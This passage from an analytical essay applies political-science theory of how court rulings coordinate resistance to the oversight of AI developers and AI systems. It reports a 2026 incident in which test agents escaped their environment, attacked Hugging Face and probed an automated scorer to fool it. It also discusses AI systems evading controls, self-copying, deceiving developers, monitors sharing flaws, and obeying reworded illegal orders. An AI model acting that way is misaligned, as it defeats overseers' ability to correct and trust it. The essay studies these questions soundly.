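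Weingast's theory therefore predicts that a ruling makes the groups more willing to challenge the ruler, while this one predicts that it makes the supporter less willing, because the cost of defying the court partly deters the ruler. That might help explain why governments sometimes ignore a ruling and no crisis follows. However, the model assumes the cost of defiance, and Staton and colleagues say that it might consist of protests or lost votes, in which case somebody still has to coordinate the protesters.

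Caution can do harm in the model, since leaders will sometimes fail to act in a real emergency. If a court strikes down emergency measures whether or not they are needed, a leader who defies it despite a heavy loss may convince others that the emergency is real. This works only if the loss from defiance is greater than the gain from a power grab but smaller than the harm from ignoring the emergency. The working paper's assumptions rule that out, because they set the gain above 1 and the harm below 1. The result therefore holds only for smaller power grabs than the model otherwise allows.

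Staton and colleagues predict that democracies are more prone to coups and breakdown when politicians attack the courts' personnel and powers, but not when they merely disobey some rulings. The prediction about disobedience is a useful test of the coordination account. David Law argues that citizens learn from each confrontation whether others will back a court. If so, unpunished disobedience should weaken the next ruling and eventually put democracy at greater risk. Disobedience should do little lasting damage if it is a normal part of bargaining between leaders and their allies.

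Independent courts can also help to end a democracy. *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026), from Harvard's Center for European Studies, questions the common view that courts protect democracy against elected leaders. Staton and colleagues point to the supreme courts of Chile in 1973 and Honduras in 2009, whose conflicts with elected presidents gave coup plotters a legal justification. The Honduran court found that President Manuel Zelaya was breaking the law and ordered his arrest. The army acted together on that finding, and soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica.

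## What an overseer's verdict on an AI system would need to coordinate a response

The Honduran army acted on a finding by judges who commanded no soldiers. Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) are often in a similar position. An evaluator or auditor can announce that a company or one of its AI systems has exceeded a stated limit, but usually can't force anyone to respond. A regulator that can impose fines or close a business relies less on others to coordinate a response, at least while the government backs it.

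A verdict might restrain a company that develops AI, or an AI system that acts against its overseers. These are separate cases, because a company and an AI system depend on different people and react to different threats.

| | A company that develops AI | An AI system acting against its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| In the ruler's place | The company's leaders | The system and any copies of it |
| Transgression | Breaking a law, a licence or the company's own safety policy | Getting round its controls, for example by copying itself to outside computers |
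| In the court's place | An evaluator, auditor, investigator or regulator | The same bodies, or the developer's safety staff |
| Audience | Customers, employees, investors, suppliers, governments | The developer, the owners of the computers it runs on, and people or AI systems whose help it needs |

The roles in the table, the six conditions below and the arithmetic are inferences from the court theory. Claims about how AI might change work and government come from the works named.

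Company leaders can foresee losing contracts and staff, so the prospect of a verdict may deter them much as it deters a ruler. An AI system would hold back only if it predicted the response and had goals that a shutdown would frustrate. Even then, it might hide its conduct instead of changing it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that goal-directed systems may deceive their developers and resist correction. Even if a verdict doesn't deter a system, it can still help people stop it.

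Stopping an AI system often takes no coordination. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can usually switch it off alone. Coordination matters when the developer refuses, or when many owners are running copies.

### Six conditions

On the court theory, a verdict can coordinate an audience if:

1. the line is stated in advance;
2. the verdict is public;
3. one body speaks with authority;
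4. the audience can withdraw something the transgressor needs;
5. joint action works where lone action fails;
6. each member of the audience expects the others to join.

Laws and licences set limits in advance. A company's safety policy does too, but the company can rewrite the policy before exceeding its limits. Technical limits are also open to dispute. For example, a policy might forbid the release of any system that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous skills. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that a test's questions may not resemble real use, that the right answers may be a matter of opinion, and that the questions may leak into the material used to train later systems. A developer could raise any of these objections to an adverse verdict.

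Existing law has some advantages over moral principles as a source of limits on AI systems' own conduct. Lawfare mentions its democratic legitimacy, small set of authoritative sources, relative precision and established ways of settling disputes. Most of these resemble attributes that Hadfield and Weingast think a coordinating institution needs.

Confidential evaluations fail the second condition. If an evaluator may report a breach only to the developer, nobody else can act on it. Writing privately to each customer would help little more, for the same reason that the sealed copies of a court's ruling did little to coordinate citizens. The developer also tends to control the evidence, such as records of what the system did during training. It can refuse access, or answer an accusation with records that nobody else can check.

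People will find it hard to coordinate a response to a company's silence, even though they may draw conclusions from it. Suppose half of all systems breach the standard, evaluators never make mistakes, and developers publish 90% of favourable reports but only 10% of adverse ones. A customer who knows that an evaluation took place and sees no report should put the chance of a breach at 90%. But she has no particular day on which to react, and she can't tell how many other customers have reached the same conclusion.

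Some secrecy is justified, since the details of a finding could help somebody build a weapon. An overseer could publish a yes-or-no verdict and withhold those details. The audience would then have to trust the verdict without seeing all the evidence, so the overseer's independence would matter more. The judges in Kessinger and Plotkin's model are funded by a tax on everyone they serve, whereas an evaluator paid by the developer knows that the developer may not hire it again after an unfavorable verdict.

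When several evaluators test the same system and disagree, the company can cite the mildest report. The evaluators could avoid this by agreeing to issue one verdict. The institution Kessinger and Plotkin describe can have several members, and it announces that a person is in good standing only if a set number of them think so. If three evaluators are each independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time, while three separate reports would conflict 27% of the time.

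The audience must also be able to withdraw something the developer needs, such as custom, skilled labour, money or specialised chips. Some can do this with little sacrifice. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, people punish someone in bad standing by keeping the resources they would have used to help him, so they lose nothing by punishing. A customer who can switch to an equally good rival product is in nearly the same position. A customer who has built a business around the system is closer to a citizen who challenges a ruler, since both give something up before they know whether others will join them.

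AI systems run on chips, which O'Keefe and colleagues regard as unusually easy to govern because they can be detected, counted and withheld, and because few firms supply them. Coordination should also be easier, since a handful of suppliers and data-centre owners can watch one another more closely than millions of customers can.

Joint action is necessary only if acting alone fails. One customer's departure rarely changes how a large company behaves, and it may put that customer at a disadvantage against competitors who keep using the system. Those competitors then resemble group B in Weingast's game. A government that uses the system for policing or defence may be even more reluctant to respond to a verdict. Rival developers might face a different problem if a verdict called on all of them to slow down. If each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, they are like the flatmates with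 the dirty kitchen, and a verdict won't help unless it brings penalties.

An AI system that has spread to many computers may be harder to stop than a ruler, because a single surviving copy might be able to spread again. A protest movement can bring down a ruler even if many people stay at home. But if ten companies find copies of an AI system on their machines, and each has an independent 95% chance of removing them all, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

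Finally, each member of the audience must expect the others to act. An overseer can help by announcing its verdicts at a time fixed in advance. Customers could also sign contracts that end automatically after an adverse verdict and publish the termination clauses, so that each could see what the others would do. Without such commitments, they would have to guess from experience, and there was little of it before developers faced a series of public findings in 2026.

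### Why common knowledge is not enough

In the game where the ruler takes 3 from both groups, a joint challenge always succeeds. Now suppose it succeeds only with probability *s*, and that each group gets 4 if it fails, just as a group that challenges alone does. If A thinks B will challenge with probability *p*, challenging gives A an average payoff of

7*ps* + 4(1 − *ps*) = 4 + 3*ps*.

Acquiescing gives A a payoff of 5, so challenging is worthwhile only if *ps* is above 1/3. Even if A is certain that B will join (*p* = 1), *s* must be above 1/3.

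| Chance that a joint challenge succeeds (*s*) | How likely A must think B is to join (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 33% |
| 0.8 | More than 42% |
| 0.5 | More than 67% |
| 0.4 | More than 83% |
| 0.3 | No level is high enough |

In the last row, both groups do better by acquiescing, even if each knows of the transgression, knows that the other knows, and is certain of the other's support. A verdict can raise *p*, but *s* depends on how much the transgressor needs what the audience withdraws.

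As in the original game, a joint challenge to a graver transgression is worth attempting at a lower chance of success, but the prospect of retaliation raises the chance required. If the ruler took a further 1 from each group after a failed joint challenge, *s* would have to be above 1/2.

### The argument that people will lose leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to think that *s* could fall over time, although they don't use this game. They argue that economies and states broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, perhaps more importantly, because they depend on people's work. For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to pay for labour.

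If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply, strikes and boycotts will become less effective. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with AI, and people who no longer earn wages have less spending to withhold in a boycott. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles will tend to lose out to competitors that don't, so this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to seize power.

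Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, which depend on citizens for taxes and staff. At present, a government that badly mistreats its soldiers and police, or the people they come from, risks a coup or having nobody to defend it. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they put any pressure on it. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could also lose revolution, historically their last resort. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that people's influence comes largely from what they can do if ignored, including stopping work, so they have less influence over a system that no longer needs their work.

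*Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that governments could use AI to shape culture in ways that make it harder for people to coordinate. In the game, *p* would then fall along with *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.9 this year and falls by 0.1 every year, while each transgression still takes 3 from each group. If each group is certain that the other will join, a joint challenge is worthwhile for the next five years. If each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will join, a challenge stops being worthwhile after three years. A trusted overseer that made each group certain the other would join would give them two more years to act, but no verdict would help after that.

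The decline might start inside the companies that develop AI. Today a developer can't easily do without its researchers, so they could seriously harm it by walking out together after an adverse verdict. If AI systems took over most of the research, a walkout would matter less, even if every researcher joined.

### Replies to the argument

In the online debate over *Gradual Disempowerment*, some critics expect people to prosper without wages because they will own shares in the AI economy or because governments will tax AI and pay them an income. Others answer that ordinary investors may struggle to hold a fair share of such a fast-changing economy, and that property rights may not survive the change. Even if the income does arrive, people who live on government payments can't pressure the government by refusing to work.

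Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government can give its citizens less attention when it doesn't depend on their taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, draws the same comparison and argues for having the tax in place before governments lose their reason to serve the public. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government that doesn't need its people may still pay them well, but they have no way to insist on it.

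People could also keep their votes after they lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but mean less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to write and carry out the laws, and because governments would lose less by taking rights away. More fundamentally, Weingast's theory suggests that a ruler who loses an election leaves office partly because he expects joint resistance if he stays. If so, votes can't fully replace the power to resist.

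Some critics expect the rest of society to deal with any organisations that drift away from human interests. AI advisers would help people notice the problem, and people could then go to court. This is plausible as long as most powerful organisations remain under human control and obey the courts. But if organisations obey courts because people have leverage over them, courts can't make up for the loss of that leverage.

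Another reply is that if AI systems reliably do what the people who direct them want, those people will keep their power, however little everyone else has. On this view, the danger is that power becomes concentrated in a few hands, leaving a smaller audience for a verdict. A few dozen people who control the most important AI systems might coordinate very well but, like Myerson's captains, have no reason to protect anyone else.

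Giving everyone a loyal AI representative might keep power more widely spread. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this would help only marginally, partly because states and corporations pursue goals of their own. The representatives could probably raise *p* a lot, since they could quickly tell one another what their owners were prepared to do. They would raise *s* only if their owners still had something to withdraw.

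The decline may also stop early or never begin. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed human soldiers and companies still needed human technicians, those people would keep their leverage and might even gain some. If only a thousand engineers could keep a country's data centres running, they could coordinate more easily than a million office workers, and each would be harder to replace. However, they might use that power only for themselves.

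These replies show that people's loss of leverage isn't inevitable, but most of them rely on institutions that people would have to set up or defend while they still had leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which also criticises the paper, accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

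### AI systems as part of the audience

If AI systems take over the work of officials, a ruler who wants to break the law will need the systems' cooperation. O'Keefe and colleagues define *AI agents* as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer as well as a human expert. They call an agent an *AI henchman* if it is loyal to whoever directs it and obeys the law only to keep that person out of trouble. Some soldiers, police and bureaucrats may refuse to help a would-be dictator, and replacing them with henchmen would seriously weaken that safeguard. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

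A henchman doesn't fear prison, so it resembles an administrator in Dragu and Polborn's model who faces no penalty. A court ruling would have no coordination problem to solve among henchmen and would influence them only through its consequences for their boss.

Lawsuits would also restrain AI agents less than human officials. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by withholding his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. But the US statute he would rely on applies only to a "person", so if the warden is an AI agent and the state is immune from suit, he may have nobody to sue. Lawfare reports that the workshop's participants disagreed about how well liability would work against private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents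 less than its human ones.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring AI agents in sensitive roles to be *law-following*, meaning designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies as the proposal's central innovation. She separates the proposal's legal foundations from its technical feasibility. The technical side is weaker because, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, current training methods can't guarantee that an advanced agent will obey any particular set of rules. An agent may follow illegal orders in a real crisis even if it refused them in tests.

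Law-following agents would change the coordination problem, because copies of one model tend to respond to an order in the same way. In the earlier example, 40 of a ministry's 400 officials could carry out an order even if the other 360 refused. If copies of one model do all the work, and the model has a 90% chance of refusing the order, the order fails nine times out of ten, but when the model does obey, no one is left to refuse. The ruler can also reword the order and try again. If he tries ten versions, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the model will obey at least once about 65% of the time.

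Using several different models would make abuse harder only if the ruler needed all of them. Suppose a government uses five models, each with an independent 90% chance of refusing an illegal order. The order has a one in 100,000 chance of going ahead if all five must cooperate, compared with 41% if any one of them can carry it out. Models trained on similar material by similar methods probably share weaknesses, so their refusals wouldn't be independent.

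AI agents also have to learn of a ruling before they can act on it. A government that runs the agents may control everything they read, which isolates them far more completely than Assad's housing complex isolated his officers. It could hide a judgment from them or falsely tell them that a higher court had reversed it. To prevent this, courts might need a direct way to send the agents rulings that the government couldn't forge or block.

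O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures that would amount to a boycott of AI henchmen. Government agents could refuse to deal with any AI agent that lacked an identity certificate showing it had passed tests of law-following. Manufacturers might be able to build chips that run only certified agents. Each agent could then check how another was designed to behave instead of guessing, much as customers could check one another's contracts. Whoever issued the certificates would have great power and be an obvious target for a ruler planning to break the law.

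AI systems could also help people restrain another AI system. Many safety proposals use trusted systems to monitor untrusted ones, because people may be unable to judge the work of very capable systems without help. The monitors become part of the audience, or part of the overseer. If they share a flaw with the system they monitor, they may all fail to report it for the same reason, and people could wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

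### Whose ruling would be final?

An agent that follows the law must decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading, but the agent might reach very unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal system by acting on them. Lawfare notes that developers would also have to choose whether the agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose.

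It seems safer for the agent to predict how a court would decide. AI systems have become much better at legal reasoning. According to Lawfare, one model earned at most a B on law school exams in 2022, and a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025. The agent should not count an action as lawful just because it expects someone to bribe the judge or hide the evidence, or because the president might issue a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that some rules binding the executive will probably never reach a court, which leaves the agent little to predict.

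An agent that predicts rulings well would refuse many illegal orders before any court had considered them. A ruling would then matter most where the agent had predicted wrongly or the law was unclear. If a ruler has filled the courts with loyal judges, however, an agent that acts on accurate predictions of their rulings will obey him.

In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a requirement for law-following agents would interfere with that authority, but leave the question open. Under the court theory, the answer is very important because if agents treat the president's reading as final even after a court has rejected it, the court's ruling can no longer coordinate their response. A president could then defy a ruling by telling the agents that it meant something else, much as officials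 read "facilitate" narrowly in the Abrego Garcia case.

If the agents treat the court's reading as final, the courts gain a power Hamilton thought they lacked. A judgment would direct every AI agent in the government, whether or not the public supported it or had heard of it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how all these agents behave, which would spread one judge's mistakes across the country and increase the pressure on judges. They suggest that panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. This would make it harder for either side to find a friendly judge, but it would give little protection if the ruler had captured the higher courts that review the panels.

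## What public findings against AI developers led to in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI, two research nonprofits and California's attorney general published their accounts of the incident at different times, so the dates show which responses came before which findings. If the coordination account applies to AI developers, some of OpenAI's customers, employees, investors or suppliers should have withdrawn their cooperation after a finding because they expected others to do the same.

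### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before any overseer was involved and before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

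METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, soon called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

OpenAI offered less than that. Starting on 29 July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days in OpenAI's offices. They could study the agents' logs only there. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to the week of the attack. METR (2026) lists what this left out, including earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's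 own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a recurrence. METR took no payment for the work.

On 18 August, before the investigators had published anything, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) linked to both reports, so readers of the company's version could easily find the independent one.

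Readers still had no single authoritative account, because investigators disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were looking for solutions to the test they were taking, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce passing answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR and Redwood had better evidence because they could read the agents' written reasoning. But they relied on AI models to help review the huge volume of logs, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found those models "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

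The narrow scope is a more serious weakness. According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for judging the incident's severity. Redwood Research also notes that its researcher and METR's didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. OpenAI was therefore the only source for the part of the story that bore most directly on whether it had fixed the problem.

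### Who responded, and when

OpenAI announced its pause eight days before the independent findings appeared, so the pause can't have been a response to what people did after reading them. The investigators had already been in the building and OpenAI knew a report was coming, so it may have paused in anticipation of publication. It could also have paused out of ordinary caution. Publication doesn't seem to have prolonged the pause, because OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after the reports came out.

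The strongest outside response came from California. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* (2026), and served a subpoena in October. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. His demands include court orders to change how the company works, the surrender of any profits from misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

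The investigators' report may have helped the state, whose complaint also puts the number of attacking agents at about 700. But Bonta can issue subpoenas and ask a judge for penalties whether or not anyone else acts, so his lawsuit is closer to ordinary law enforcement than to a boycott. In Law's terms, the public findings may have served as an alarm for him, but he didn't need them as a signal that others would act.

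Federal legislators who wanted new rules needed others to join them, because a bill needed a majority in Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called the incident a potential catalyst for legislation. He was already co-sponsoring one bill on advanced AI and asked to join another, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. These bills show only that some legislators wanted to respond.

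Neither Forlini nor The Indian Express describes a customer, investor or supplier leaving OpenAI over the findings. Some may have left without telling anyone, but that can't encourage others to follow, so even many such departures wouldn't be the joint response that the theory describes.

By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had fired them for violating clear policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and say they never got a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

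Whoever is right, their colleagues learned that dealing with outsiders can be dangerous. In Weingast's game, if a challenge reduced a player's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the player would need a two-in-three chance that others would join, up from one in three. A few visible dismissals could therefore keep many employees quiet even if their opinion of the company fell.

### Findings that cover several developers at once

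Customers who want to punish one developer need a better one to switch to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

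Findings like these are more informative than a report on a single company, but they make a poor basis for a boycott. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic because of the institute's findings moves to another company that the same findings cover. A boycott like the one in Hadfield and Weingast's model would mean doing without the leading AI systems, which few businesses would choose while their competitors kept using them.

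OpenAI used this in its reply to California. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The reply doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate, but it may discourage customers from leaving. An overseer could weaken this defense by running the same tests on every developer and publishing a ranking of the results. Customers would then know which company to leave and which to choose, and each could guess that the others had drawn the same conclusion.

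### Slowing down together

The audience for findings against one developer also includes the other developers, each of which might agree to slow down if it expected its rivals to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause alone only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A simple game shows why a developer might take this position. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two equally advanced developers each decide every few months whether to slow down or race:

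| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

In a single round, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a free-rider problem, so no announcement would change what they do.

Repetition can turn this into a coordination problem, provided that each developer can see what the other is doing. Suppose each slows down for as long as it has no evidence that the other is racing, and races for good once it has. A developer that cheats gets 4 per round until somebody exposes it and 2 per round afterwards. If *q* is the chance of exposure in each round and δ is the discount factor, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

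δ(1 + *q*) ≥ 1.

With a δ of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of exposure per round is enough to deter cheating. With a δ of 0.6, the chance must be at least two in three, and if δ is below 0.5, even certain exposure won't deter it. A developer that expects the race to be decided within a year or two has a low δ, because it doesn't expect many rounds in which to regain what it gives up now. Even when exposure is likely enough to deter cheating, it is still a stable outcome for both developers to race forever, so they need some reason to expect each other to slow down.

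In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to create that expectation with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" used the same phrase. Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

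Amodei and Altman had no judge to announce a ruling, but their public exchange could still shape expectations, since each company and its employees knew what the other had promised. They agreed to pace the frontier without defining how fast was too fast, so neither could easily accuse the other of breaking that promise. The promise on evaluators was much easier to check. Evaluators inside each company might also be able to tell whether the company was really slowing down, which would raise *q*.

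### A promise that outsiders could check

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that assess AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The engagements are short, and the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, which OpenAI describes as narrower than what METR had proposed.

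Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, as do the three researchers OpenAI had fired. Balesni recalled asking his colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised access. Anthropic's agreement with METR made the gap between Altman's promise and the auditors' access easier to see. It offered METR's staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, tools and systems, except for a few categories of information such as model designs.

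Altman's promise therefore worked quite well as a stated line, since several critics looked at the agreements and independently decided that OpenAI had not kept it. But the coordination account requires a joint response as well as a shared judgement, and these critics were the people best placed to make one.

OpenAI wanted to present its programme as independent, and it needed credible outsiders to do that. It would have struggled if all four organisations had refused to sign without employee-level access. If only one had refused, OpenAI could have gone ahead with the others, and the one that refused would have learned nothing about OpenAI's models. Weingast's two groups of citizens face the same problem.

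The assessors had good reasons to sign, however. Partial access might reveal dangers, and a first round could lead to better terms. OpenAI and Transluce have said they plan a longer follow-up with broader access in early 2027. The nonprofits also have to keep developers willing to work with them. According to a footnote in the July investigators' report, their work depended on "strong working relationships with companies". An evaluator that can examine a developer only by invitation cannot easily punish that developer for breaking a promise.

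According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for developers trying to slow down together. The assessments may reveal a great deal about how OpenAI's models behave, but they would do little to reassure a rival that OpenAI was keeping an agreement to slow down.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump, by contrast, said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'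 Safety Accord*).

It runs to a single page and asks each company for four layers of oversight, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into systems they shouldn't;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
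- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

As a focal point, the accord has some of the strengths of an elite pact. It is short, and the signatories all made the same promises on the same day in front of the press. But each company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and rivals have nothing to respond to unless the company publishes the report. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things.

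A board committee might restrain a company without publicity. If its members can remove the chief executive quickly, they resemble the captains in Myerson's model. But like the captains, they may not protect outsiders, since directors normally answer to shareholders. They would have more reason to act on a safety failure that threatened the company's value than on one that mostly endangered outsiders.

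The accord also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. The company presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. It may well be right about the accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. People can therefore disagree about whether OpenAI kept its word, depending on whether they judge it by the accord or the promise. This is a mild case of the rival focal points that can divide citizens over a ruling.

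The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. So it was too soon in early December to know how a company would respond to an unfavourable audit.

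### What the public gets to read

The bodies that now judge AI developers differ widely in what they can tell the public.

| Who judges | What they examine | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Mainly one week of the July incident | A 91-page report |
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
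| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of OpenAI's models during training | Some findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |
| An auditor under the accord | Whether a company's controls work | Whatever the company releases |
| A California court | Whether OpenAI broke state law | Normally a public judgment |

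Redaction does less damage if the assessor can say that it happened. METR stated, in a passage reposted by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions about the July incident except where the report said so. Under Apollo's terms, which go further, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

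That last rule partly solves the problem of coordinating a response to silence, because a published refusal has a date and every reader knows that others can read it too. A published refusal is still weaker than an adverse finding, because readers don't learn what OpenAI declined to confirm.

Laws on incident reporting mostly require developers to inform officials instead of the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. It exempts the reports from public records requests, although from 2027 the office must give the legislature an anonymised summary each year. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in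 that injured nobody might therefore fall outside the law, which helps explain why Subramanyam could call reporting such incidents voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which must protect trade secrets in the reports.

Officials can act on confidential reports, and developers may be more candid if they know a report won't become public. But customers can't coordinate around a report they haven't seen, and they can't tell from a summary without names which company to leave.

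In California's lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. If he is right, the public disclosures covered only about a third of them. The figures come from a complaint that hasn't been tested in court, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger one doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

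### Whether people still notice

A long series of incidents can also be hard to follow even when a company publishes them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* groups its findings by month on a single running page. This is convenient for people who already read the page, but an addition to it is much less noticeable than a new report.

Coverage of the California lawsuit suggests that the Hugging Face incident still represented all the others in November. The complaint describes a long pattern, including access to Australian government websites and an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. Bonta alleges that the training run involved in that escape continued for two hours after the company detected the problem. Yet Associated Press, SDP Noticias, CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) and IBTimes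 UK, in both its articles, all named Hugging Face in their headlines.

Five headlines are a small sample and don't measure how many people read the articles, but they show what editors expected readers to recognise four months after the event. Coordination depends on a similar expectation. People who want others to join them in responding to OpenAI's conduct can refer to "Hugging Face" and expect to be understood, but they probably couldn't do the same with the other incidents in the complaint.

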